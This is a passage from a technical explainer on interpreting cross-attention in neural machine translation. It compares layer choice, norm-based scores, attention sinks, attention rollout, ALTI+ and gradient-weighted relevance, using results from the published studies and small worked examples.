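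This is also why the early layers can outweigh the late ones under the usual rule: those that follow the word just read all put their weight on the same "wrong" source word. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that the late layers usually outweigh the early ones, since the average does better under the usual rule than under the shifted one for all three language pairs. Perhaps the late layers' weights are more concentrated, but the error rates alone cannot confirm that. Averaging only layers that follow the same word, such as layers 1 to 3 with the shift, would at least avoid the conflict.

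### How a layer comes to follow one word or the other

To test whether a decoder vector represents the word just read or the next word, Chen and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate model that predicts a word from the vector. For each layer, the probe maps the decoder's vector into the space of word embeddings (the vectors that represent words on entry to the model). They then checked which word in the same sentence had the nearest embedding. They tried three versions of the probe, which left the vector unchanged, applied a linear map, or applied a small neural network.

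With the neural network, the probe identified the word just read more than 98% of the time in every layer. It identified the word to come 83.5% of the time in the best layer and was especially inaccurate in the lowest layers. This supports the shift, since the vector at step i + 1 is a more reliable stand-in for $y_i$ than the vector at step i. Some of the gap may arise because the experimenters compared the vectors with a reference translation. Where the model would have chosen a different word, there's no reason to expect its vector to identify the reference word.

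The probe results don't fully explain the attention pattern, however. The vectors in layer 5 still identify the word just read almost perfectly, yet the attention in that layer follows the word to come. A probe detects what information a vector contains, but the attention weights depend on which part of that information the layer's query maps select. The residual connections probably keep the word just read available in every layer, even after later layers stop using it to query the source.

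Which word each layer aligns also changes during training. Chen and colleagues measured the alignment error rate under both rules at successive stages of training a German-to-English model. At first, layers 3 and 4 learned to align the word just read, and layers 5 and 6 the word to come. As the translations improved, layer 4 shifted towards aligning the word to come, while layers 1 and 2 began to align the word just read. At the best checkpoint, layer 3 aligned the word just read most accurately, and layer 5 the word to come.

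Layer 4's change of role may explain its middling error rate of 55.7% under the shifted rule. The change also means that a layer number taken from one model can be wrong for another with the same architecture but less training. The split between early and late layers seems more general than the exact numbers. Kobayashi and colleagues found a matching pattern in 2020, and the blog post on NLLB-200 reports that alignment in early layers also appears in M2M-100, another multilingual model.

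### Choosing a layer without human alignments

Since the best layer can vary, Chen and colleagues' label-free way of choosing it is useful. It picks the layers on which models for the two translation directions disagree least. Let $A^{a}_{x\to y}$ be the links from layer a of the forward model and $A^{b}_{y\to x}$ the links from layer b of the reverse model. The method chooses

$$(a^*, b^*) = \underset{a,\,b}{\arg\min}\ \mathrm{AER}\left(A^{a}_{x\to y},\, A^{b}_{y\to x}\right),$$

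where the reverse model's links take the place of the human ones in the error rate. On about 1,000 German–English sentence pairs held out from training, the lowest disagreement was 34.2%, when both models used layer 3, which is also the best layer by the human alignments. Layers 5 and 6 disagreed with every layer of the other model at rates above 84%.

Checking whether two models agree is a good way to catch a mismatch between layer and rule, because the mismatch shifts their links in opposite directions. Suppose a sentence pair has the same word order in both languages, and we read late layers with the shifted rule. The German-to-English model links each English word to the German word one place too far along. The English-to-German model links each German word to the English word one place too far along, so each English word is linked to the German word one place too early. The two sets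 of links are two places apart and almost never coincide. This check could still miss errors that don't depend on direction, such as both models linking a function word to the same unrelated content word.

### Aligning a word does not explain its prediction

Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2021), in *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences*, trained German–English models with six layers and four heads per layer. The models' average alignment error rate was 29.8% when they aligned the decoder input token and 47.7% when they aligned the decoder output token. They still chose to align the output token when studying how the model makes its predictions. In their view, aligning the input token shows how closely the decoder's representation of a word resembles the encoder's representation of its source, but explains less about how the source influenced the output.

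The objection is clearest when the decoder reads a word that the model would not have written. Suppose a model is about to translate *Schloss* as "lock", but an experimenter makes it continue from "castle" instead. At the next step, an early layer may well put most of its weight on *Schloss*, because that is the source of "castle". The link is correct, but it cannot explain the choice of "castle", which the experimenter made. Even when the model writes the word itself, the shifted weights are computed after the choice. Chen and colleagues call the shift an interpretation method because it works on an ordinary translation model without extra training. That is fair if the aim is to show that the model has learned which words correspond, but it doesn't make the weights a faithful account of a prediction.

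The usual rule is not automatically faithful either. Its error rate is hard to interpret because, as Ferrando and Costa-jussà also point out, the human links belong to the reference translation, but the model may have been about to write something else. In one of their examples, the source begins *Herr Kommissar*, the reference begins "Commissioner", and the model's own first word is "Mr". Attention to *Herr* at that step would make sense for "Mr", but the usual rule would count it as an error. The shifted rule avoids this mismatch because the decoder has received "Commissioner" as input by then. Part of its lower error rate therefore comes from a better match between the weights and the human labels, and does not imply that the early layers are more informative about the model's choices.

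The weights in the early layers may still matter for predicting the next word. When the decoder has just read *jetzt* and is about to write *weiß*, an early layer's weight on "now" is part of the computation that produces *weiß*. It might help the model track its progress through the source, or supply context for choosing the next word. For word alignment, that weight is noise under the usual rule, but a faithful explanation of *weiß* would have to include it if the prediction depended on it. One way to test this is to switch off cross-attention in layers 1 to 3 and measure the change in the next word's probability.

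## High weights that carry little information

The end-of-sentence marker that closes each input to a translation model has no meaning to translate, yet it can receive far more cross-attention than all the words together. In *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, Mutisya and Mugane (2026) added up the cross-attention in the 600-million-parameter NLLB-200, which has 12 decoder layers with 16 heads each, as it translated 1,000 English sentences into Swahili, Kikuyu, Somali and Luo. Special tokens, mainly the end marker, took between 78% and 87% of the weight, and language tags and punctuation took another 4 to 5%, which left between 9% and 17% for the words. When the target languages were German, Turkish, Chinese and Hindi, the words received between 17% and 20%.

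An average over every layer and head of this model therefore mostly reflects attention to the end marker. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) calls such a token an "attention sink". A token is a sink only if its attention weight is both high and out of proportion to what the token contributes, so we need a way to measure that contribution.

### Weight times vector length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, pointed out that analyses of attention usually look at the weights and ignore the value vectors that they multiply. They wrote the head's output at step i as

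$$y_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, f(x_j), \qquad f(x) = (xW^V + b^V)\,W^O.$$

Here $x_j$ is the encoder's output at position j and $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The function f turns $x_j$ into a value vector and then applies this head's part of the matrix that mixes the heads. Kobayashi and colleagues score each input position by the length, or norm, of the vector that it actually adds to the sum:

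$$\lVert \alpha_{ij} f(x_j) \rVert = \alpha_{ij}\, \lVert f(x_j) \rVert.$$

An invented example with two input tokens and two-dimensional vectors shows how the two measures can disagree:

| Token | Weight | f(x) | Length of f(x) | Weighted vector | Norm-based score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Haus* | 0.2 | (3, 4) | 5 | (0.6, 0.8) | 1.0 |
| End marker | 0.8 | (0.4, −0.3) | 0.5 | (0.32, −0.24) | 0.4 |

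The end marker's attention weight is four times that of *Haus*, but the weighted vector for *Haus* has a norm two and a half times as large. The head's output is the sum of the two weighted vectors, (0.92, 0.56), and most of it comes from *Haus*.

Kobayashi and colleagues first tested the idea on BERT, an encoder-only language model. Its heads put a lot of weight on the separator token at the end of each passage. For that token, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of f(x) was −0.69, so the largest weights tended to fall on the shortest vectors. The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. Frequent words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, although their attention weights were not noticeably different. Much of BERT's information about which tokens matter is therefore in the vectors, and a plot of the weights would not show it.

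To score a whole layer, Kobayashi and colleagues add the vectors from all the heads before taking the length:

$$\Big\lVert \sum_h \alpha^h_{ij}\, f^h(x_j) \Big\rVert.$$

Ordinary head averaging counts every head equally. In this score, a head that adds only a tiny vector has little effect, and two heads that add opposite vectors cancel out, as they do in the model.

### Norms improve alignment in every comparison

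For translation, Kobayashi and colleagues trained German-to-English models with six encoder and six decoder layers and scored them by alignment error rate. They tried models with four and eight heads per layer, and matched the attention to either the word about to be predicted or, with the one-step shift, the word just read. These are the error rates in per cent, averaged over five training runs with different random seeds:

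| Word matched | Measure | 4 heads: weights | 4 heads: norms | 8 heads: weights | 8 heads: norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word to come | Mean of the layers | 68.4 | 62.9 | 70.4 | 63.2 |
| Word to come | Best layer | 47.7 | 41.4 | 49.3 | 43.4 |
| Word just read | Mean of the layers | 68.5 | 60.4 | 76.6 | 59.9 |
| Word just read | Best layer | 29.8 | 25.0 | 38.7 | 26.3 |

Using norms instead of weights lowers the error rate in all eight comparisons, by 5 to 17 points. The gain is largest in the eight-head model for the word just read. Going from four heads to eight raised the best layer's error rate by 9 points with weights but by about 1 point with norms. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that the larger model may have more heads that don't align words well. If those heads add only short vectors, they would distort an average of the weights but have little effect on the norm-based score.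 The norm-based results also varied less between training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points for that best layer, against 8.9 with weights.

The mean error rate across layers remains high, at around 60% or more. In this study, it is the mean of six separate error rates, so it indicates the error to expect from picking a layer at random. Using norms reduces this error somewhat, but choosing the right layer matters much more. For the word just read, the best layer's norm-based error rate is more than 30 percentage points below the mean in both models. This is what we would expect if the early and late layers follow different words, because measuring the contributions correctly does not change which word a layer follows.

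Kobayashi and colleagues did not test a map averaged over all layers, but if the average were based on norms, the layers with the longest vectors would dominate it. In the four-head models, the layer with the highest average norm had an error rate of 25.0% for the word just read, equal to that of the best layer, and 83.0% for the next word. The eight-head models gave almost the same results (26.5% and 83.7%). A norm-based average over all layers would therefore probably favour the word just read, and might explain the next word less well than an average of weights.

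For alignment alone, the highest norm seems useful for choosing a layer without human labels, if one reads the attention one step later. It is less reliable for choosing a head. The head with the highest norm had an error rate of about 25% in four of the five four-head models, but 77.5% in the fifth.

Some of the advantage of norms may come from how the study treated the end marker. When a word's highest weight fell on the marker, Kobayashi and colleagues counted the word as unaligned. They think earlier studies probably removed the marker before choosing the highest weight. This may partly explain why Garg and colleagues and Chen and colleagues got error rates of about 33% from plain weights on the same German–English test set, compared with 41.4% for norms here. The models also differed in size, so the results aren't directly comparable. Still, ignoring the marker before computing norms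 is worth trying when the only goal is word alignment.

### Removing the marker before or after averaging

Mutisya and Mugane recommend removing the marker, along with punctuation and language tags. They set the weights on these tokens to zero and rescale the rest to sum to one:

$$a^{*}_j = \frac{a_j m_j}{\sum_k a_k m_k},$$

where $m_j$ is 1 for words and 0 for everything else. They do this separately for every head, layer and decoder step, and only then average. The order matters, because rescaling a head that had almost all its weight on the marker makes it look as decisive as the others.

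Suppose that one head has found the right source word, A, and three others have put nearly everything on the end marker:

| | Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on end marker |
|---|---|---|---|
| One active head | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Three idle heads, each | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.95 |
| Remove the marker, then average | 0.37 | 0.63 | – |
| Average, then remove the marker | 0.77 | 0.23 | – |

Rescaling each head before averaging turns each idle head's 0.01 and 0.04 into 0.2 and 0.8, and the three idle heads then outweigh the active one. Averaging first keeps their weights on the words small, so A easily ranks first. The norm-based score has a similar advantage because it also counts each head according to how much it adds to the output.

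Mutisya and Mugane found that attention was spread much more evenly over the input after filtering. With the decoder reading reference translations, its cosine similarity to a perfectly even distribution rose from 0.37 to 0.71. They interpret this as the true pattern of attention to words, which the marker had hidden. But some of the evenness could come from idle heads whose tiny leftover weights the filter had magnified. Scoring the filtered patterns against human alignments would help to separate the two explanations, but Mutisya and Mugane only inspected examples.

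### A switch between the source and the text already written

Ferrando and Costa-jussà asked why a model would give high attention weights to tokens that carry little information. In their German–English models, the source's end marker and final full stop both had value vectors of nearly zero length. They sorted the best layer's alignment errors into five types. Three types linked to these final tokens made up 60.6% of the errors when they matched attention to the word about to be predicted.

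They propose that the model uses the final tokens to control how much it takes from the source. Attention weights must sum to one, so a head cannot give every source position a weight of zero, but it can get nearly the same result by putting its weight on a vector close to zero. Cross-attention then adds almost nothing, and the decoder's own vector passes through the residual connection. That vector contains information about the prefix, the part of the translation already written. A high weight on the end marker would then mean that the model needs little from the source at this point.

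*Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024) describes the same pattern in the decoder self-attention of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. In the head it examines, most of the weight falls on the token that requests a transcription. That token's value vector is small, so the head changes the decoder's vector very little. The paper reports similar patterns in all of the decoder's layers and heads.

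If the switch account is right, the final tokens should receive more weight when the next token follows mainly from the prefix. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found this tendency for particles and for the last pieces of words that the tokenizer had split. For example, once a model has written "Commission", it may need little more from the source to add "er". They also used perturbation and gradient methods to estimate how much the source and the prefix each influenced a prediction. The final tokens tended to receive more weight where the prefix had more influence.

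Other studies support the idea that some output words depend little on the source when the model generates them. Li and colleagues separated source-dependent words from prefix-dependent words and found similar results for German–English and Chinese–English. In German–English, prediction difference had an error rate of 33.9% on source-dependent words and 65.2% on prefix-dependent words. FastAlign's error rate on the prefix-dependent words was 38.5%, so many of them did have a counterpart in the source, but the model apparently relied on it less than on the preceding text.

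The end of the translation is an extreme case. Moradi and colleagues (2019) changed a recurrent model's attention weights in three ways, and for 94% of the end markers it produced, at least one of the changes left the output the same. In *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020) found a large drop in the source's influence at the same step in a transformer. Both models seem to depend heavily on something other than the source words they attend to when they end a sentence.

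Idioms are a harder case for the switch account. In *Can Transformer be Too Compositional?*, Dankers, Lucas and Titov (2022) ran about 37,000 English sentences through the Helsinki group's translation models for seven European languages. Each sentence contained a phrase such as "kick the bucket", used either figuratively or literally. They compared figurative phrases that the model paraphrased with literal ones that it translated word for word. In the paraphrases, attention from the translated word was lower on the matching English noun, somewhat higher on the rest of the idiom, and clearly higher on the end marker. This held for all seven languages, and they took it as a sign that the decoder was collecting little information from the source.

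But a model that translates "kicked the bucket" as "died" must have got that meaning from the source, because the words generated so far don't supply it. The information may have come through the idiom's other words, or through a layer or head with different weights. Some of it could even have come from the position of the end-of-sentence marker, if the encoder stored information about the sentence there. High weight on the marker is therefore weak evidence that an output word depends little on the source, even if most heads are idle at that step.

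### The residual connection and the last layer

In a follow-up study, *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation*, Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues (2022) measured the residual connection directly. They split the output of each cross-attention block into one vector per source position and one for the residual connection, then assigned a larger share of the contribution to vectors closer to the block's full output. This is one step of their ALTI+ method, which traces relevance through the whole model.

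At layer 5, ranking source positions by these contributions gave an alignment error rate of 38.8%, compared with 41.4% for norms and 47.7% for weights. A version of the norm-based score that also accounted for the residual connection and the rescaling after it gave 42.5%, slightly worse than the simpler norms. In the example Ferrando and colleagues plotted, the end marker had large attention weights but contributed almost nothing.

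They also correlated the weight on the end marker with the contribution of the residual connection. The correlation was high in almost every layer and highest in the last ones. They concluded that the model uses the final tokens to skip the source and draw more information from the prefix.

Part of this correlation follows from how it was measured, because the contributions of the source positions and the residual connection always sum to one. If the end marker's vector is close to zero, moving weight onto it shrinks what the source positions add, so the residual connection's share has to rise. The correlation confirms that the marker's vector is small enough for this to happen in a real model, but not that the model skips the source because the prefix is enough to predict the next word.

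A prediction can also depend on the source even when a layer puts little weight on the source words. By layer 6, the residual connection carries information that earlier layers retrieved from the source, along with information about the prefix. If layer 5 has already retrieved *Schloss*, layer 6 can put nearly all its weight on the end marker. The prediction still depends on *Schloss*, although a plot of layer 6 would suggest that the model had stopped using the source.

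This gives a more specific reason to distrust the last layer as an explanation. When most of its weight is on the end marker, the layer adds little at that step. The remaining weights at best describe a small late adjustment, and rescaling them to sum to one would make that adjustment look like the whole explanation. This fits Garg and colleagues' suggestion that layer 6 works with content that layer 5 has retrieved. Norms also measure only what layer 6 adds, so an explanation of the prediction has to include the earlier layers.

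### Does attention "largely explain" the predictions?

Ferrando and Costa-jussà go further, claiming in their paper's title that attention weights fail to align words "but largely explain model predictions". Their evidence for the failure is solid, since they used a standard test set of 508 hand-aligned sentence pairs. They give less evidence that the weights explain predictions. They showed the contributions of the source and the prefix for one worked sentence, and did not report a correlation between those contributions and the attention weights over the test set. The 2022 study used 1,000 sentences, but it measured what happens inside each cross-attention block, not how that affects the prediction.

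Even if the switch account holds generally, it explains less than the title suggests. The weight on the final tokens would indicate how much a layer takes from the source at each step, but most people who look at attention want to know which source word mattered. Whether *Schloss* or *König* mattered more depends on how the remaining weight is divided between them.

Voita and colleagues' results also conflict with the idea that the end marker contributes almost nothing. They applied a propagation method to an English–French transformer, using 1,000 test sentences of equal length. Over the whole translation, the source's end marker had more influence than any other source position. The final punctuation mark and the last word before it also had above-average influence. They suggest that the model may use these tokens to track the distance to the end of the sentence or to identify its tone.

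The two findings may be compatible, because a token can have a large effect without adding much to the sum. In the two-token example above, the end marker has 80% of the weight but supplies only a short vector. If we delete it, *Haus* gets a weight of 1 and the head's output becomes (3, 4), more than four times as long as before. Voita and colleagues' method also passes relevance back through the softmax that produces the weights, so it can credit the marker for keeping weight away from *Haus*, while the norm-based score cannot. Alternatively, the marker may influence other positions inside the encoder. The norm-based score would then credit those positions, whereas the propagation method would trace the influence back to the marker.

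*On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) gives another reason not to dismiss short vectors. It examined sink tokens in large language models that handle several types of input and found that their vectors, though short, acted as a shared bias, adding a common term to the output at every position. Removing most of the attention to the sinks did not improve performance, but turning the heads' outputs further towards the sinks' value vectors did. Cross-attention in translation models may work differently, but its almost-zero vectors should not be assumed to have no effect until someone has tested them.

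The most direct test of the switch account would be to take weight off the end marker at chosen steps and check whether the predicted word changes. Moradi, Kambhatla and Sarkar (2021) ran similar experiments on recurrent models in *Measuring and Improving Faithfulness of Attention in Neural Machine Translation*. They used the same three disturbances as in 2019 (removing the largest weight, making all the weights equal, and shuffling them) and got much the same result. In their German–English model, 76% of content words changed under all three, but only 32% of function words did.

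Moradi and colleagues then trained the model further with an added penalty for keeping the same output when the weights were wrong. The share of function words that changed rose from 32% to 86%, with no loss of translation quality. How closely the output depends on attention is therefore partly a result of training, and can differ between models with the same architecture. They left transformers out of the study because different heads may be faithful to different degrees, which makes a single score for the whole model hard to define.

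## Tracing relevance through all layers instead of averaging them

Decoder layers run in sequence, so what layer 2 of a six-layer decoder retrieves has to pass through layers 3 to 6, which may keep it, dilute it or combine it with other information. An average over layers ignores this. It counts every layer's weights equally, as if each layer had retrieved its information separately and sent it straight to the output, and it would be the same if the six matrices came in reverse order.

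Averaging cross-attention weights also cannot reveal how the encoder mixes information between words, because that mixing happens before cross-attention. The weights apply to the encoder's output positions, each of which already contains information from other words. If the encoder has copied information about *König* into its vector for *Schloss*, a decoder layer can attend only to *Schloss* and still use the information about *König* to choose "castle".

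### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed multiplying the attention matrices of successive layers instead of averaging them. They first average the heads within each layer to get one matrix $A^{(l)}$. They then mix in the identity matrix I, which stands for the residual connection, and multiply:

$$\tilde{A}^{(l)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(I + A^{(l)}\right), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)}\,\tilde{A}^{(L-1)}\cdots\tilde{A}^{(1)}.$$

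The entry of R in row i and column j is the total weight of all paths from input token j to position i in the last layer. The weight of a path is the product of the weights along it.

An invented example with two tokens and two layers shows how this differs from the plain mean. Each cell gives the weight on position 1 and then on position 2:

| | Attention in layer 1 | Attention in layer 2 | Plain mean | Rollout |
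|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.64, 0.36 |
| Position 2 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.48, 0.52 |

Including the residual connection changes the rows for layer 1 to (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6), and the first row for layer 2 to (0.6, 0.4). After layer 1, token 1 therefore makes up 0.8 of position 1 and 0.4 of position 2. In layer 2, position 1 takes 0.6 from itself and 0.4 from position 2, so token 1's share of position 1 is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64.

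The mean ranks token 2 first for position 1 and token 1 first for position 2, and the rollout reverses both rankings. The reversal at position 1 would occur even without the residual term. Token 1's share would then be even larger, 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.76, because layer 2 attends mostly to position 2, which by then contains mostly token 1. Swapping the two layers would change the rollout for position 1 to 0.52 and 0.48 but would not change the mean.

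Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a six-layer encoder that predicts whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. For 2,000 sentences, they blanked out each word in turn and measured the effect on the prediction. They then computed the rank correlation between these effects and the attention from the position that the classifier uses:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
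|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in that layer | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout up to that layer | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Rollout scores 0.71, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention. Layer 1's attention alone reaches 0.69, so it would have worked almost as well for anyone who knew to pick that layer. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, rollout's correlation with input gradients was only 0.13, compared with 0.09 for the last layer's attention.

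These are encoder-only models. Abnar and Zuidema warn that rollout needs an adjustment for decoders, where the mask hides later tokens and so favours the early ones. *AtMan* (2023), which proposes a rival perturbation method, tried rollout on decoder models that take images as input and found large artefacts at the last two image patches.

### ALTI+ scores the source and the prefix separately

Rollout doesn't directly fit an encoder-decoder model, because each prediction receives information from the source through cross-attention and from the prefix through the decoder's self-attention. ALTI+, the method of Ferrando and colleagues, traces both routes and replaces attention weights with an estimate of what each position contributes.

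The output of an attention block at position i, $\tilde{x}_i$, is, apart from a constant term, a sum of vectors $T_i(x_j)$, one per input position. Each of these vectors already takes account of the weight, the value vector, the mixing of the heads and the rescaling that follows. The closer a vector is to the full output, the larger its contribution:

$$d_{ij} = \lVert \tilde{x}_i - T_i(x_j)\rVert_1, \qquad c_{ij} = \frac{\max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - d_{ij})}{\sum_k \max(0,\ \lVert \tilde{x}_i\rVert_1 - d_{ik})},$$

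where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. In the earlier example of *Haus* and the end marker, the weighted vectors were (0.6, 0.8) and (0.32, −0.24), and their sum was (0.92, 0.56). By this measure the sum has a length of 1.48. The vector for *Haus* is 0.56 away from it and the marker's vector 1.4 away, so, leaving the residual connection aside, their contributions are 0.92 and 0.08. Their attention weights were 0.2 and 0.8.

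The tracing then takes three steps:

1. Multiply the contribution matrices of all the encoder layers, as in rollout. The result, $C_{\mathrm{enc}}$, gives the share of each source word in each encoder output.
2. In every decoder layer l, split each position's vector into contributions from the encoder outputs, $S^{(l)}$, and contributions from the prefix, $P^{(l)}$. The prefix's share is whatever arrives through the residual connection around cross-attention, divided among the prefix tokens according to the decoder's self-attention.
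3. Work up through the decoder, adding what each layer takes from the source directly to what it inherits from the layer below:

$$R^{(1)} = S^{(1)}C_{\mathrm{enc}}, \qquad R^{(l)} = P^{(l)}R^{(l-1)} + S^{(l)}C_{\mathrm{enc}}.$$

The last $R^{(l)}$ contains the scores for the source words, and the product $P^{(L)}\cdots P^{(1)}$ gives the scores for the prefix. For each prediction, the source and prefix scores together sum to one.

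Suppose a decoder has two layers and only the start marker precedes the word it is about to predict. Layer 1 takes 60% of its output from the source, and layer 2 takes 10% from the source and the other 90% from layer 1. The source's total share is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.64, whereas the mean of the two layers would be 0.35. The recursion therefore handles cases where layer 5 has already retrieved *Schloss* and layer 6 adds very little.

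It's less clear how accurate the full trace is. At layer 5, ALTI+ has an alignment error rate of 38.8% (averaged over five training runs, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points), against 47.7% for attention weights. This is good evidence for using contributions in place of weights, but Ferrando and colleagues calculated the error rate from layer 5's cross-attention contributions alone, without the encoder product or the decoder recursion. The full trace might even score worse, because it gives some relevance to context words such as *König*, which human annotators don't link to the output.

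### How much of an encoder output comes from its own word

The first step of ALTI+ also measures context mixing. In the six-layer German–English model, an average of 41% of each encoder output came from the input token at the same position. In M2M, a multilingual model with 12 encoder layers, the figure was above 47%. So even if cross-attention puts all its weight on the position of *Schloss*, more than half of what it retrieves there may have come from other words.

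Each token still contributes far more to its own representation than it would if every token in the sentence contributed equally, which helps to explain why cross-attention can align words. An earlier study by Brunner and colleagues put a token's own share at only about 10% in an encoder-only model, although a classifier could still identify the original token 93% of the time. The percentage evidently depends on the model and on how one measures a contribution, and a word can remain identifiable even when its share is small.

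Standard rollout assumes much more mixing because it gives the residual connection a fixed weight of one half in every layer. That weight alone preserves only 1/64 of the original token after six layers and 1/4,096 after 12. The share can be larger only if positions attend to themselves or information returns through other positions. ALTI+ estimates the residual connection's share from the vectors, so it can keep more of the original token where the model does.

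Separate scores for the prefix show dependencies that no cross-attention map can contain. In a Spanish–English example from M2M, "for" depended on the earlier word "thanks", and "Williams" on "Mr.". Ferrando and colleagues also induced hallucinations, which are fluent translations that have little to do with the source, by inserting an unknown-word token into the German–English model's prefix. They counted a translation as a hallucination when its BLEU score fell from at least 20 to 3 or less. In these cases, the source's total contribution dropped, and it had little influence on the output. Hallucinations that arise naturally, without a disturbed prefix, may look different.

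ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward networks, which can strengthen or erase what a vector already contains. It also stops before the final step that turns the decoder's vector into word probabilities, so if "castle" and "lock" are both possible at some step, each source word gets the same score for either one. Ding and colleagues' objection to attention therefore also applies to ALTI+.

### Weighting each head by its gradient

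Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, make the explanation specific to one output by bringing in gradients. They choose an output score y, such as the score for "cat", and compute its derivative with respect to every attention weight. They then multiply each weight by its derivative, set negative results to zero and average over the heads:

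$$\bar{A} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\max\!\left(0,\ \frac{\partial y}{\partial A^{(h)}}\odot A^{(h)}\right).$$

Here H is the number of heads, and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. Suppose one head puts 0.9 on the end marker with a derivative of 0.01, another puts 0.3 on *Haus* with a derivative of 0.5, and a third puts 0.6 on *See* with a derivative of −0.2. Their products are 0.009, 0.15 and −0.12, and the negative one is set to zero. *Haus* gets nearly all the relevance, although it had the smallest of the three weights. Unlike ordinary head averaging, this method gives idle heads very little influence.

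The method keeps three relevance matrices and updates them layer by layer. $R^{ee}$ relates encoder positions to each other, $R^{dd}$ does the same for decoder positions, and $R^{de}$ relates decoder positions to encoder positions. The first two start as identity matrices and the third as zeros. Each type of layer has its own rule:

$$\text{encoder self-attention:}\quad R^{ee} \leftarrow R^{ee} + \bar{A}R^{ee}$$

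$$\text{decoder self-attention:}\quad R^{dd} \leftarrow R^{dd} + \bar{A}R^{dd}, \qquad R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + \bar{A}R^{de}$$

$$\text{cross-attention:}\quad R^{de} \leftarrow R^{de} + (\bar{R}^{dd})^{\top}\,\bar{A}\,\bar{R}^{ee}$$

The encoder rule is the same kind of product as rollout, but it uses gradient-weighted matrices and no rescaling. In the cross-attention rule, $\bar{R}^{ee}$ and $\bar{R}^{dd}$ account for earlier mixing. To compute the barred matrices, Chefer and colleagues subtract the identity matrix, rescale each remaining row to sum to one, and add the identity back. Without this normalization, the gradient-weighted entries would be so small that each position would seem to contain almost only its own token.

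The method still adds the decoder layers together to produce the final map. This resembles layer averaging, except that gradients determine how much each layer and head counts for the chosen output.

### The test on an object detector

Chefer and colleagues tested the method on DETR, an object detector with an encoder-decoder transformer. The encoder processes a grid of image features. The decoder processes a set of vectors called object queries, each of which can produce one labelled box. It processes all the queries at once, so there is no previous or next word as there is when a decoder generates text.

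DETR had learned to draw boxes, not outlines. For each confident detection in 5,000 images, the experimenters turned the relevance map into a mask by applying an automatic threshold, and compared the mask with a human-drawn outline of the object. They scored the masks by average precision (AP) and average recall (AR), where higher is better and 100 is perfect:

| | Rollout | Raw attention | Grad-CAM | Partial LRP | Transformer attribution | Chefer and colleagues |
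|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP | 0.1 | 5.6 | 2.3 | 4.7 | 7.2 | 13.1 |
| AP, medium objects | 0.1 | 9.6 | 2.3 | 8.0 | 10.4 | 14.4 |
| AP, large objects | 0.2 | 6.9 | 4.7 | 5.1 | 12.4 | 24.6 |
| AR | 0.4 | 11.7 | 5.5 | 10.4 | 13.4 | 19.3 |
| AR, medium objects | 0.1 | 21.8 | 5.9 | 19.9 | 21.0 | 23.9 |
| AR, large objects | 0.9 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 8.0 | 19.4 | 33.2 |

Grad-CAM weights attention by gradients. Partial LRP weights the heads by scores from a propagation method, and Transformer attribution, an earlier method from the same group, combines gradients with propagation. The new method is best on every measure. Its advantage over raw attention is largest for large objects and small for recall on medium ones.

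"Raw attention" here means cross-attention from the last layer only. Every other method in the table except the new one also takes its cross-attention from that layer, including rollout, which combines it with the rollouts of the encoder's and decoder's self-attention. Chefer and colleagues didn't test the second-to-last layer or an average over layers. Ding and colleagues' comparison in translation had the same gap, and there attention beat saliency in most cases once Chen and colleagues used a better layer. Nobody knows whether the same would happen in DETR, but 5.6 is the score for one layer and shouldn't be read as a score for cross-attention in general.

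In ablations that help separate the effects of the method's parts, Chefer and colleagues removed three in turn: the rescaling of the self-attention matrices, the accumulation of relevance (so that each update replaced the old matrix instead of adding to it), and the correction for self-attention in the cross-attention rule.

| Version | AP | AR | AP, medium objects | AR, medium objects | AP, large objects | AR, large objects |
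|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13.1 | 19.3 | 14.4 | 23.9 | 24.6 | 33.2 |
| No rescaling | 11.7 | 18.0 | 13.9 | 23.9 | 20.9 | 29.2 |
| No accumulation | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| No self-attention correction | 11.5 | 17.8 | 13.8 | 23.8 | 20.5 | 28.6 |

The last row is the most useful for choosing between tracing and averaging. In this version, each decoder layer adds its gradient-weighted cross-attention to the total, without accounting for mixing in the encoder. It still scores 11.5, roughly twice the score of raw attention. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from gradient weighting and from using all the decoder layers, and only 1.6 points from tracing relevance back through the encoder. The ablations don't include a plain sum without gradients, so we can't separate the effect of gradient weighting from that of using all the decoder layers. The collapse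 without accumulation is harder to interpret, because that change discards earlier layers and also removes the term for the residual connection.

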